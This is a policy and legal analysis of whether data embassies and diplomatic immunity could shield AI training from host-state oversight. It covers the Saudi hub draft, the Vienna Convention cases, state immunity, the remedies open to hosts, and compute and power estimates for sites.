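CMS and O'Connell point out that "AI" appears only in the draft's title, while the text refers to "advanced technologies". The draft's stated aim is to attract foreign governments and companies to "develop and adopt" these technologies for peaceful purposes. On any ordinary reading, training a model is developing an advanced technology. In virtual hubs, the protected content also includes software and data that a customer processes, so the storage argument that Luxembourg could use against Estonia would fail here. The words "peaceful purposes" might exclude a model built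 for weapons, but most frontier models have both civilian and military uses, and their developers would describe them as civilian.

The draft covers AI work, but CMS's guide describes it as a regime for data hosting that does not govern AI systems or models. The draft does not require anyone to declare a large training run or test the resulting model, so any such duty would have to come from the guest's law or whatever Saudi law still applied.

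Between April and June 2026, Saudi Arabia consulted on a Responsible AI Policy. According to DGA Group, it would sort AI systems by risk, require registration and create audit obligations for public and private bodies. If the kingdom adopted both this policy and the draft hub law, a developer in an ordinary Saudi data centre might have to register a system while a competitor in a hub did not. The drafters could prevent this by stating which Saudi rules continue to apply inside a hub.

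### Who would answer for a hub

The guest state is answerable for private and extended hubs. It must guarantee that an extended hub's operator complies with the relevant laws and with international best practice, which Pinsent Masons says covers data protection, cybersecurity and data centre services. An operator could meet all of those standards while training a model that no authority had examined for dangerous capabilities.

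Oversight of a hub therefore depends mostly on who the guest is. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, thinks a hub could allow the EU's AI Act to apply to a site in Saudi Arabia without complex implementation. That would put the site under stricter AI rules than its neighbours. Bloomberg suggested, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM, that data embassies could also give Washington control over computing power in Saudi Arabia and help keep advanced military AI from China.

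The kingdom would keep some powers over the hubs. O'Connell writes that its authorities could enter a private hub for a fire or a national emergency, and a national emergency sounds broader than the emergencies in Luxembourg's agreements. A "Competent Authority" would also keep a register of hubs and monitor their compliance with standards for security, privacy and lawful conduct. Monitoring would at least give officials a reason to ask questions, though O'Connell's summary lists no right to inspect a training run.

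Saudi Arabia keeps its widest power over virtual hubs. Its authorities could act if they reasonably considered that hosting or processing content "could constitute" a harmful act against the kingdom "or any other state". That low threshold could plausibly cover training a model designed for cyberattacks. A third country that felt threatened could cite the statute when asking Saudi Arabia to intervene, but the Saudi government would decide, and it might not want to drive away companies it had invited.

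Investors see the same discretion as a risk. Stephen Beard, a property adviser in Dubai, praised the proposal in Computer Weekly's *Data embassies and US embargo halt give Saudi AI hope* but asked, "Who decides the law in Saudi Arabia?" The cabinet could terminate any hub to protect security or sovereignty, so a developer would be unwise to treat such a site as permanently beyond the host's reach. The cabinet might not use that power, though, and an overseer would be unwise to rely on it.

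### Plans, products and blueprints

The other frameworks are further from law. In January 2026 G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, announced "Digital Embassies", a framework for agreements between governments, and "Greenshield", a set of technical controls run by its subsidiary Core42. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that the United Arab Emirates (UAE) had recently made data embassy agreements with France and Italy, but gave no terms. Nighat writes that India is exploring an arrangement with the UAE, and that Singapore has considered a presence in GIFT City, an Indian financial district.

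| Framework | Status | Can a private developer benefit? | Is training covered? | Which government is answerable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G42's Digital Embassies | Announced; G42 named no government that had signed | Perhaps as a government's contractor | Probably | The guest, once a host has agreed |
| Greenshield | Commercial product | If its contract allows | Probably | Whichever governments already have authority; a contract cannot change this |
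| UAE with France and with Italy | Reported agreements, terms not given | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| India and the UAE | Under exploration | Not settled | Not settled | Not settled |
| World Economic Forum framework | Non-binding blueprint, May 2026 | Yes; a guest may be an organisation | Yes | The guest |
| Tony Blair Institute proposals | Policy advice, May 2026 | Only in support of a state's purposes | In the fourth tier | The guest |

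G42 compares sovereignty to "a flag that travels with a workload", but a workload that moves from Abu Dhabi to a data centre in Europe enters the territory of a state that may not have agreed to any such arrangement. G42's announcement partly reflects this by limiting the portable jurisdiction to "agreed Digital Embassy environments". Core42 has AI clusters in North America, Europe and the UAE, so an official would need an agreement for each location where the workload might run.

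Without such an agreement, Greenshield can still control who logs in and keep records for audit. Both are useful to a customer and could be useful to an inspector, but neither gives a data centre immunity from a search warrant. A UAE regulator could also start with Core42, the operator, which belongs to an Abu Dhabi company, unless a treaty prevented this.

For the reported agreements with France and Italy, it makes sense to ask the foreign ministry for the signed text and proof that it is in force. Computer Weekly's sentence doesn't specify which side would host the other's data. If French data is stored in the Gulf, French law might still apply to it, but if France is the host, its own officers might be denied access.

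The two policy papers differ on who can benefit from a data embassy. The World Economic Forum describes compute as the processing capacity used "to train and deploy AI models", so its digital embassies could house training. Its framework is a blueprint that gives no rights until governments copy it into an agreement. The Tony Blair Institute requires a "sovereign purpose" as well as legal protection, and warns that access to foreign compute does not automatically count as a digital embassy.

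Officials could usefully borrow the requirement that a workload serve a public function. A ministry that rents chips abroad to run its benefits system meets that requirement, but a company training a model for general sale does not. If the applicant cannot name the state function that the workload serves, the case for embassy treatment is weak, however the site is marketed.

### The charge of sovereignty washing

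Nighat argues that data embassies may give countries the appearance of sovereignty without real control, and calls this "sovereignty washing". Even Estonia's site depended on companies such as Microsoft, Dell EMC and Ericsson, and Saudi Arabia's plans depend on Nvidia, Google and Oracle. A guest country's law can apply inside the data hall while foreign companies control the chips, software and updates. Nighat borrows the term "sovereignty-as-a-service" from Grohmann and Costa Barbosa for this kind of arrangement. Nighat sees the greatest danger in embassies working just well enough that governments stop asking who controls the technology.

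Supporters accept that this dependence exists but argue that keeping compute at home would not remove it. The World Economic Forum says that Nvidia dominates the design of AI chips and that one Taiwanese company makes more than 90% of the advanced ones. A ministry that built its own data centre would probably fill it with the same hardware. The Tony Blair Institute therefore advises guests to choose their dependence deliberately, keep control of encryption keys, identities, access and audits, and design their systems so they can switch providers.

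This reply works well for backups, because a company that stores an encrypted register without the key can delete or withhold it but cannot read it. It is weaker for AI, because chips ordinarily have to work on decrypted data, and the people who run the cluster may be able to see or change what it does. Hardware that keeps data encrypted in memory can reduce this exposure, but the guest then has to trust the manufacturer.

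For oversight, the dispute is about whether the government responsible for a site can actually account for what happens there. Closing the site to the host's officers is easier to defend if the guest's officials can see what is running. If a cloud company holds the logs and the guest has only a signed agreement, neither government knows what is running. Before giving consent, a host could ask the guest to demonstrate that its own staff can read the logs, revoke the operator's access and stop a job. If the guest has to ask the vendor to do each of these, the host should be cautious about treating it as an overseer.

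### What the drone strikes of March 2026 changed

In March 2026, drones struck AWS data centres in West Asia, a region that had been marketing itself as a safe place for other countries' data. Nighat reports that airports froze, a stock market shut and businesses stalled. The Tony Blair Institute also reports that drones and other munitions significantly damaged data centres across the Middle East.

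Embassy status would not have stopped the drones. A treaty can oblige the host to guard a building, but the attacker is usually not a party to it, and a host with inadequate air defences cannot meet the obligation. Bahrain's decree deals only with jurisdiction over content and doesn't promise to guard the building. The Saudi draft would have the kingdom protect private hubs, but that protection would be only as good as its ability to defend other sites nearby.

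The obvious response to such attacks is to keep copies in several countries. The Tony Blair Institute recommends spreading systems across jurisdictions and providers where feasible, and making them easy to restore elsewhere. This is plainly right for a population register, but each copy of a dangerous model's weights is another set of files for an overseer to find, possibly under a different treaty with its own list of people who may not enter. A strike could also destroy the logs of a model's training while the model survived abroad.

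An official who receives an application that cites resilience should ask where every planned replica will be and which legal regime applies there. The answer may also expose a weak application. A state that wants to survive a war has reason to place copies in two or three distant countries, but a single very large AI data center in a region that drones have recently attacked does little to keep any government running.

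## Testing the claim of immunity against diplomatic law

A state that has no hosting agreement, or whose agreement protects too little, may instead invoke the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*. Almost every country is a party, so the state would have nothing new to negotiate. It could install AI chips in its existing embassy, or lease a data hall and declare it part of its mission. In both cases, it would tell the host's inspectors that they may not enter.

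Lawyers and governments disagree about how far the convention would help. Three lawyers at Baker Botts, writing for Bloomberg Law, say that the diplomatic treaties apply only to traditional missions and that relying on them alone would be risky. Austria takes a position more favourable to the guest. It listed a "data embassy" beside ordinary missions among the places whose computing infrastructure is inviolable, in a 2024 statement quoted in *Diplomatic and consular law*, a reference page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre CCDCOE. Austria does not say in that sentence where the status comes from, so it may have been assuming a special agreement like Estonia's.

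### What counts as part of a mission

Article 1 of the convention defines a mission's premises as buildings, or parts of buildings, "used for the purposes of the mission". Ownership is irrelevant, so a leased hall could qualify. Raab-Gray and Marelli argue that the similar concept in agreements with international organisations could cover a separate, identified part of a data centre with dedicated servers, but they do not think it covers shared servers that process an organisation's data alongside other customers' data. By the same reasoning, a cloud company's building does not become part of a mission's premises because an embassy rents ordinary cloud computing from the company.

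Article 3 of the Vienna Convention gives an open-ended list of a mission's functions: representing its state, protecting its nationals, negotiating, reporting on local conditions, promoting friendly relations, and developing economic and scientific relations. A guest state could call a training run scientific cooperation, but that is unconvincing if the host has not been told what the model is for. A few servers that translate an embassy's dispatches plainly serve the mission, but a model that a company will sell to the public does not. Even a model for the guest's own ministries is doubtful, because running a benefits system at home is not an embassy's job. Owning the model helps the guest under Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg, but under the Vienna Convention the guest must also show that the model is connected with the mission.

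The data centre's location may settle the question of immunity sooner. Under Article 12, a mission needs the host's prior express consent to open offices in a different locality from the embassy. Developers tend to build large data centres where land and power are available, which is seldom in a diplomatic quarter. A host can therefore refuse a data centre two hundred kilometres from the capital without addressing AI. Article 21 obliges the host to help a state obtain premises, but only those "necessary for its mission".

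### When the host can refuse a building

A hall in the capital is a harder case, because the convention has no rule on who decides whether a building there belongs to a mission. The International Court of Justice (2020) answered that question in a dispute between Equatorial Guinea and France.

French investigators were looking into how Teodoro Nguema Obiang Mangue, a minister and the son of Equatorial Guinea's president, had paid for his property in France. In September and October 2011, they seized luxury cars at and around 42 avenue Foch in Paris. The day after the second seizure, Equatorial Guinea told France that its mission had been using the building for years, and signs reading "Embassy premises" went up. France rejected the claim a week later and again each time the embassy repeated it. Investigators searched the building in February 2012, and in July a judge froze it for possible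 confiscation.

The Court held, by nine votes to seven, that the building had never become part of the mission. It reasoned that the convention lets a host expel an unwanted diplomat but has no equivalent for an unwanted building. If a sending state could impose its choice of building, the host would have to either protect it unwillingly or break off relations. The host may therefore object, without prior consultation or an existing law on the subject. The objection must be timely and must not be arbitrary or discriminatory.

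France met these conditions easily. It had good reason to think nobody was using the building for diplomacy, and recognition might have obstructed a criminal case that was under way. Equatorial Guinea also still had a recognised embassy elsewhere in Paris. A host that receives a note declaring a chip hall to be diplomatic premises could object on similar grounds, and should do so in writing within days. Some hosts, including Germany, South Africa and Brazil, avoid the problem by requiring approval in advance.

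The judgment gives less help to a host that has already accepted a building as diplomatic premises. France consistently refused to recognise the building in that case, so the Court did not have to decide whether a state may withdraw recognition later. A host that accepts a data hall therefore cannot be sure of being able to reverse that decision. Britain's Diplomatic and Consular Premises Act 1987 lets a minister withdraw recognition if international law permits it. In 2012 the British government pointed out this power to Ecuador, which was sheltering Julian Assange in its London embassy, but did not use it.

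The case also shows that a weak claim can delay enforcement. In December 2016, while the case was pending, the Court ordered France to treat the building as inviolable. French courts later convicted Obiang and ordered the building confiscated, but France could not carry out the confiscation. The protection lasted four years, until the judgment, and a developer could train several generations of models in that time. The Court could hear the case because both states had accepted its jurisdiction under an optional protocol to the convention. An official should check whether the host and the guest have both accepted it.

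### Why misuse does not open the door

Suppose the host has accepted the premises and then learns that the embassy is renting chips to an AI developer. Article 41 forbids using the premises in ways incompatible with the mission's functions, and the purpose clause in Estonia's agreement is similar. Article 42 bars diplomats from commercial activity for personal profit. The rental would very probably breach Article 41, but under Article 22 the host's officers would still need the head of mission's consent to enter.

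Iran tested this rule after militants seized the United States embassy in Tehran in November 1979 and held its staff hostage. Iran's leaders endorsed the militants' actions, and its foreign minister defended the country's conduct by accusing the United States of 25 years of interference and crimes in Iran. The International Court of Justice (1980) found the accusations unproven and said they would not have justified Iran's conduct even if true. It said diplomatic law "itself provides the necessary means of defence" against abuse. A host country may expel diplomats without giving reasons, and if the abuse is serious, it may break off relations and close the mission.

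The Court called these means "entirely efficacious", because a diplomat about to lose his privileges will leave. That argument works well for spies, whose work usually stops when they go home, but it is much less convincing for a cluster of AI chips, which engineers can operate over a network from another country. Even if the host expelled everyone in the building, the training run might continue until enough hardware failed.

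The judgment does allow police who catch a diplomat committing an assault or similar offence to arrest him briefly to prevent the crime. A host might argue by analogy that its officers can enter a data hall to stop a run that is about to cause serious harm. But the passage is about people, and Denza recognises no emergency exception for premises.

A better argument for the host rests on the definition in Article 1. If the mission's premises are the parts of a building used for the mission, Article 22 does not protect a room full of rented chips. The text supports this reading, but the host would be judging the use of a room it has never seen. Iran could have used the same reasoning, since espionage is not a proper function of an embassy either, and the 1980 judgment would mean little if a host could enter whenever it decided that a room had lost its status. The argument is strong for a separate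 building that the mission has openly turned over to another use, but a cautious official should assume that Article 22 applies to a room inside a working embassy.

### The hostel at North Korea's embassy

North Korea's embassy site in central Berlin covered 6,000 square metres, but the embassy had only five diplomats. In 2007 North Korea leased its former consulate building to a German company, which opened the City Hostel Berlin, with about 450 beds. Talmon (2021), in *Germany takes three and a half years to enforce UN sanctions*, reports that under a lease signed in 2016 the company was to pay the embassy 38,000 euros a month for 15 years.

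Running a hostel is hard to reconcile with Article 41. The hostel openly took paying guests, and Berlin's authorities had issued its operating permits. Germany moved to close it only after the UN Security Council responded to North Korea's fifth nuclear test by adopting Resolution 2321 in November 2016. The resolution required all states to stop North Korea from using property in their territory for anything except diplomatic or consular activities.

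Germany first put pressure on the embassy, which denied that the resolution was valid. In August 2017 the embassy gave in and terminated the lease, but the company refused to leave. The embassy then sued for eviction but did not pay the advance on court fees for about twenty months, and the court did not serve the papers while the fee was unpaid. The court never heard the case because the authorities closed the hostel by other means.

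The customs office tried to fine the company 107,000 euros and its director 5,000 euros, but a court acquitted both in March 2019. The German regulation punished "leasing" or "renting", which under German law required payment of rent, and nobody could prove that the company was still paying. The UN resolution and the EU regulation that implemented it were broader and would have covered rent-free use of the building.

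Local authorities finally succeeded by using Berlin's general police law, which lets them act against breaches of any applicable law. In November 2018 they ordered the company to stop using the building. The company appealed, which delayed enforcement until the higher court ruled against it in spring 2020. By then the pandemic had also closed Berlin's hotels to tourists. The hostel closed permanently on 29 May 2020, three and a half years after the resolution.

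Berlin addressed its order to the hostel's private operator, not to the embassy, as Max Jürgens explains in Völkerrechtsblog's *When your landlord is North Korea*. A host could use the same approach against an AI developer that rents space from an embassy, because a tenant does not acquire its landlord's immunity. The host would have less evidence than Berlin did, because anyone could see that the hostel was open, while a developer could deny that it was training anything.

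Some of the delay was avoidable. Talmon thinks it happened mainly because nobody felt responsible. The foreign ministry wanted the hostel closed but had no power to close it, while the authorities that had the power regarded UN sanctions as a matter of international politics. A host country could name one responsible authority in advance. It could also make it an offence to use chips on diplomatic premises for an undeclared training run, whether or not anyone pays rent, and let stop orders take effect even while they are being appealed. Fines would need to be much larger than Berlin's, since 107,000 euros would hardly deter a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

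### Could model weights be "archives"?

Article 24 makes a mission's archives and documents inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be". Whether weights count as archives matters mainly for copies held outside an accepted embassy, such as on a laptop in a hotel, with a cloud company or in the hands of a whistleblower. Inside the embassy, Article 22 already protects all property from search and seizure.

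The convention does not define archives, but its 1963 counterpart for consulates defines them to include papers, films, tapes, registers and "ciphers and codes". Ciphers do not record anything the mission did, so the weights of a model that an embassy uses to draft or translate its messages could reasonably count as archives even though they don't either. The case for a company's commercial model is weaker, because Article 24 protects the archives "of the mission", and putting someone else's file on an embassy server does not obviously make it the mission's own.

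The UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018) helps to determine whether a file belongs to a mission's archive. It was part of a long dispute over the Chagos Islands, a British territory in the Indian Ocean whose inhabitants Britain had removed. The islanders wanted to use a cable, published by WikiLeaks, that the American embassy in London had sent to Washington. The government objected that the cable belonged to the embassy's archive. According to the court's summary, the leaked copy had probably come from the State Department or another foreign recipient, so a court could admit it. Lord Sumption considered a document part of a mission's archive if the mission's staff control it.

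If a court applied that test to weights, it would ask who controls each copy. Raab-Gray and Marelli cite two scholars, Buchan and Tsagourias, who find control where an organisation can "access, modify and delete" the data or transfer them, even if others can too. The guest therefore has an argument if the embassy's own staff can do this, but a very weak one if only the developer's engineers have the passwords. Like the State Department's copy of the cable, a copy at the developer's offices would be outside the mission's archive even if it were identical to one inside. The host's police could seize it under ordinary law unless another immunity applied.

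A whistleblower's copy is a harder case. UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2018) explains that the host's courts may not use documents from a mission's archive without an express waiver or extraordinary circumstances, such as state security. If an embassy technician copied archived weights and gave them to the regulator, the regulator might not be able to use them as evidence. The protection can end once a document is public, even if it was leaked wrongfully, but that would help an overseer little because anyone could then run the model.

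A host might prefer to inspect the files remotely. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study by international experts of how the law applies to cyber operations, includes a rule that electronic archives, documents and correspondence are inviolable. CCDCOE notes that the experts disagreed about part of this duty as it applies to stored material, and weights are stored most of the time. This gives a host some room for argument, but hacking an embassy's servers would still be a serious legal risk. Moulin, in *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, considers that these protections apply online only between the sending and receiving states, so the convention may not restrain other countries' intelligence services.

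### Moving weights and chips

Article 27 protects a mission's communications "for all official purposes" and makes its official correspondence inviolable. Messages between a commercial model and its customers are not official correspondence. But if they travel encrypted through the same cable as the ambassador's reports, the host state cannot easily tell the two apart, and intercepting everything would breach the convention.

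Weights can also leave on a disk in the diplomatic bag. The bag may contain only diplomatic documents and articles for official use, and a company's model is neither. The host still may not open or detain the bag, and the 1961 convention sets no limit on its size. Under earlier custom, a host that suspected abuse could challenge a bag, and the sending state then had to take it back or allow a supervised inspection. Denza recounts that the convention's drafters considered keeping this option but dropped it.

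Chips are easier to control when they arrive as ordinary freight. Article 36 lets a mission import articles for its official use free of duty, but subject to the host's laws and regulations. A customs officer may reasonably ask why an embassy with a dozen diplomats needs five thousand AI chips. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the host can refuse to treat the shipment as official. This is the host's best chance to control the hardware, because once the chips are inside an accepted embassy, Article 22 protects them too.

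### State immunity and its commercial exceptions

If a guest cannot show that a hall belongs to its mission, it may claim state immunity instead, arguing that the hall's contents belong to a foreign state. State immunity protects states and their property from other countries' courts. It is legally separate from diplomatic immunity, though Denza describes the two as closely intertwined. It does not make an ordinary building inviolable or require the host to guard it. Most countries now deny state immunity for commercial dealings.

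Article 10 of the 2004 UN Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property removes a state's immunity in court cases about its commercial transactions with foreign people or companies. To decide whether a contract is commercial, a court looks mainly at its nature. The court may also consider the contract's purpose if the parties agreed to this or if its own country's practice treats purpose as relevant. A contract to buy ten thousand chips is commercial by nature, even if the buyer wants them for national defence. The convention needs thirty ratifications to enter into force, so an official should check whether it binds both states. Courts already treat parts of it as customary international law.

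A court that rules against a state cannot always seize its property. Under Article 19, a court may enforce a judgment against property that the state uses, or intends to use, for something other than "government non-commercial purposes", but the property must also have a connection with the body that was sued. Article 21 protects property used for a diplomatic mission. Under these rules, a court could seize chips that an embassy rents out by the hour if they are in an ordinary data centre, but probably not if they are in the embassy.

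The United Kingdom's State Immunity Act 1978 takes a similar approach. A foreign state has no immunity in proceedings about a contract to supply goods or services, whatever the contract's purpose. It also has no immunity for other commercial or industrial activities, unless it was exercising sovereign authority. Training a model for sale looks like an industrial activity, while training one to break an enemy's codes looks like an exercise of sovereign authority. A general-purpose model might serve both purposes, and a court would have to decide whether immunity applied from whatever evidence of the model's purpose it could obtain.

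Under the British act, a court cannot issue an injunction against a foreign state without its written consent, so even a regulator that won its case could not get an order to halt the run. If a creditor tries to seize property on the ground that it is commercial, the head of the state's mission can certify that it is not in commercial use. The certificate stands unless the creditor proves otherwise, which is hard to do without access to the data hall. In 1984 the House of Lords protected a Colombian embassy's bank account because the embassy used it for its running costs, even if some payments were commercial. A cluster that did some diplomatic work might get the same protection.

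These exceptions were designed mainly for creditors and customers and are of limited use for AI oversight. A developer that paid for chips and never received them could sue the guest state, but a regulator is not a party to that contract. The limits on who can claim immunity help the regulator more. A private developer has no immunity of its own, so a court could still grant an injunction against it. Under the British act, even a separate state-owned company is immune only for acts of sovereign authority, and only where the state itself would have been immune.

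### What the host can lawfully do

The table ranks the host's remedies by how quickly they could take effect, with the cheaper one first where the speeds are similar.

| Remedy | Speed | Cost to the host | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object to the building's diplomatic status | Days | Low | Uncertain once the host has accepted the building |
| Protest, and ask for consent to inspect | Days to ask | Low | The guest may refuse or not reply |
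| Expel diplomats or reject other staff | Days to weeks | Moderate; the guest may retaliate | Does not stop a run that engineers operate from abroad |
| Break off relations and close the mission | Days to weeks | Very high | The weights can leave with the staff |
| Order a private operator or its suppliers to stop | Weeks if the order takes effect at once; years if appeals suspend it | Moderate | Does not bind the guest state or allow entry |
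| Take countermeasures outside diplomatic law | Weeks to months | Moderate to high | Cannot include entering the mission |
| Sue in the International Court of Justice | Months for an interim order, years for a judgment | High | Both states must have accepted the Court's jurisdiction |

Asking the guest to consent to an inspection takes little effort and may work better than expected. A guest with nothing to hide could admit inspectors once without giving up its legal position, or consent in advance, as parties to inspection treaties do. A refusal proves nothing by itself, because most governments would refuse to let foreign officials search their embassy's computers. Also refusing to say what the chips are for is more suspicious.

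Expulsion is most useful if the guest has put the developer's engineers on the mission's staff. As technical staff they are immune from criminal prosecution, unless they are nationals or permanent residents of the host. But the host can reject any of them without giving reasons, and under Article 11 it can require the mission to keep to a reasonable size. An engineer who was never on the mission's list has no diplomatic immunity, and the police can question him as soon as he leaves the building.

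A countermeasure is a normally unlawful act that a state may take in response to another state's breach. The host could, for example, suspend a trade concession. The UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility exclude measures that violate the inviolability of diplomats, premises or archives, so a host cannot justify a raid on the hall as a countermeasure.

A host can break off relations quickly, but doing so achieves less than one might expect. Under Article 45, the host must still "respect and protect" the premises, property and archives, even in an armed conflict. In 1984 someone inside Libya's mission in London shot and killed a policewoman. Britain broke off relations and let everyone in the building leave, and police searched it within days. Britain held that premises are no longer inviolable after a break, though the International Court of Justice had said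 in 1980 that their inviolability must still be respected. A host that followed Britain's example might get to inspect the chips, but the weights would probably be gone. Staff could carry them out in a diplomatic bag, and Article 44 obliges the host to provide transport for departing staff and their property if they need it.

If the host has not yet accepted a site, the obvious choice is to object, and it can also refuse to provide a large new electricity connection. If it has accepted the site, it makes sense to ask the guest state for consent and serve a stop order on any private operator on the same day, because waiting for a diplomatic reply could use up the weeks in which the order would still matter. If the guest state runs the chips itself and will not talk, the host has only more drastic options left, and it should consider how much computing the building could do before expelling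 an ambassador over it.

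## Calculating how much training and how many models an immune site could hold

A host can estimate what a closed building could train without going inside, because the compute of a training run depends on only four quantities:

training compute = chips × peak operations per second × utilisation × seconds

Chips rarely reach their peak speed, because they spend time waiting for data from memory and from other chips. Utilisation is the share of peak speed they achieve over the whole run.

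Take one GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips from the American company NVIDIA. Each chip can do 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the rack does

72 × (2.5 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10²³ FLOP.

A run of 10²⁵ FLOP therefore needs about 18 racks, and each further factor of ten in compute needs ten times as many.

### Checking the inputs

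The 40% is an assumption. If the operator managed only 30%, it would need a third more racks.

The peak speed used above, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second per chip, is the "dense" figure from the research firm SemiAnalysis. NVIDIA lists 360 × 10¹⁵ for the whole rack at 16 bits, or 5 × 10¹⁵ per chip. That "sparse" figure is twice as high because it assumes that the chips can skip half the numbers because they are zero, which training seldom allows.

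A fair estimate of electricity use is 130 kilowatts a rack. *Colossus 2*, a profile of a very large data centre in Memphis by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI, cites a company filing that gives about 110,000 GB200 chips and 210 megawatts (MW), which works out to 137 kilowatts a rack.

The newest hardware in full production is NVIDIA's Vera Rubin rack, which also has 72 chips. According to NVIDIA, each chip does 4 × 10¹⁵ dense operations per second at 16 bits and 17.5 × 10¹⁵ at 8 bits, and a 100 MW site holds 40,000 chips. This implies about 180 kilowatts per rack. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform in depth* gives 1.8 kilowatts per chip, so the chips alone would use about 130 of the 180 kilowatts.

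| Racks and power for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB200, 16-bit | 18 racks, 2 MW | 180 racks, 23 MW | 1,800 racks, 230 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 16-bit | 12 racks, 2 MW | 112 racks, 20 MW | 1,100 racks, 200 MW |
| Vera Rubin, 8-bit | 3 racks, 0.5 MW | 26 racks, 5 MW | 260 racks, 46 MW |

At 16 bits, the new chips need fewer racks but almost as much power. The large saving comes from 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise. Developers can do much of a training run in 8 bits but usually keep some steps at higher precision, so a real run on Vera Rubin would probably fall between the last two rows.

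An official who knows only a site's power supply can use it to estimate how much training the site could do. Each megawatt of computing equipment can perform about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days on GB200 racks at 16 bits, and up to five times that on Vera Rubin at 8 bits. If the power figure covers the whole site, part of it goes to cooling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* assumes that a whole site draws 1.2 to 1.4 times as much power as its computing equipment.

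Less efficient chips need more power for the same work. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia uses 170 MW to match the compute of 81,000 of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. That is about two and a half times the power per unit of compute at Colossus 2, so a run that takes 23 MW on GB200 racks might take nearly 60 MW at the Huawei site.

The operator can also use fewer chips for longer. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP spread over a year needs about 45 GB200 racks and 6 MW. A year is a sensible upper limit for the calculation, since longer runs are unlikely under current conditions, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*. A host that must give 24 months' notice to end a hosting agreement, as Luxembourg must with Estonia, should calculate for the full year, not just 90 days.

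### Legal thresholds and the largest runs

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", and it gives the developer extra duties. California's SB 53, enacted in 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The European Commission can amend the EU's figure, so an official should check the version in force before relying on either number.

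The hardware for a training run at the EU threshold would fit in one or two rows of a data hall, but a rack of AI chips uses perhaps ten times as much electricity as a rack of ordinary servers. A hall built to store registers may have room for 18 such racks but no way to cool them. A late request for liquid cooling at a backup site would give the host good reason to ask what has changed.

Reaching California's threshold takes a larger data hall, but one that a government might plausibly want. NVIDIA is working with a company called Noetra on a national AI site in Japan with 27,500 Vera Rubin chips. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, those chips could do about 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, using roughly 70 MW. A guest state that rented the same capacity abroad for its own ministries would have enough compute to pass California's threshold three times over in that time.

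The largest known training run, for Grok 4 from Elon Musk's xAI in 2025, was bigger. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take about 900 GB200 racks and 116 MW for 90 days. Epoch AI also finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Another year of that growth would bring the largest run to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would take about 580 MW for 90 days on the same type of rack.

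But a frontier model may need much less. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released this year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ alone could miss capable models. Anthropic supported SB 53 but has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ for large developers since June. It expects the lower threshold to affect it more than most competitors, which makes the recommendation more credible.

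These figures are compatible, because Epoch AI's is for the largest training run that outsiders can estimate, while Anthropic's covers most of one company's models. Anthropic's figure matters more for assessing a site. If a model near the frontier takes 10²⁶ FLOP or less, a hall with 23 MW of GB200 racks could train one, but an assessor who used Grok 4's training run as the benchmark would wrongly dismiss the hall as too small.

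### When a site becomes too large to hide

The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2, at 1,246 MW. A training run using the whole site could reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about two days, long before two governments could appoint arbitrators. But a site this large would be easy to distinguish from a records vault. Colossus 2 needs gas turbines, rows of cooling fans and more electricity than San Diego uses on average, and Epoch AI followed its construction in satellite images.

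Epoch AI says that sites under 100 MW are harder to find, and it generally includes only those that will reach roughly 100 MW when complete, with a lower cut-off outside the United States. Its power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. That is accurate enough to distinguish a leading training site from a backup hall, but a site estimated at 20 MW could have 15 or 28 MW, so it is unclear whether a 90-day run there would exceed California's threshold.

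A run at the scale of Grok 4 would therefore probably need a site visible from outside, at least if it used GB200 racks at 16-bit precision. A run at the EU threshold needs about 2 MW, and an outsider could easily miss a load of that size among the other tenants of a commercial data centre. The local power company would see the load on its meter but might have no reason to connect it with AI.

### Storing weights and running them

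Storage barely limits how many models a site could hold. A model with two trillion parameters (weights) takes up 2 terabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single drive. A petabyte of storage fills only part of one rack and would hold 500 such models. Copying one over a connection of 10 gigabits per second takes less than half an hour.

Any data embassy, even one that only keeps backups, has room for the weights of every existing frontier model. An overseer therefore can't tell from a site's size whether it holds a stolen or undeclared model.

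Running the model takes more equipment. A GB200 chip has 186 gigabytes of memory, so loading the 2 terabytes alone takes eleven chips, and each conversation needs further memory. SemiAnalysis describes operators spreading large models over dozens of chips within one rack, whose chips share about 13.4 terabytes of memory.

Under the assumptions below, that rack could serve roughly 1,800 people at once. Large models often use only some of their parameters for each token, which is a word or part of a word, so suppose this one uses 100 billion. Each token then takes about 2 × 10¹¹ operations, or two per parameter used. The rack's peak at 8 bits is 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. Serving users uses a smaller share of this peak than training does, so suppose it achieves 5%. The rack would then produce about 90,000 tokens per second, enough to give each of the 1,800 users 50 tokens per second.

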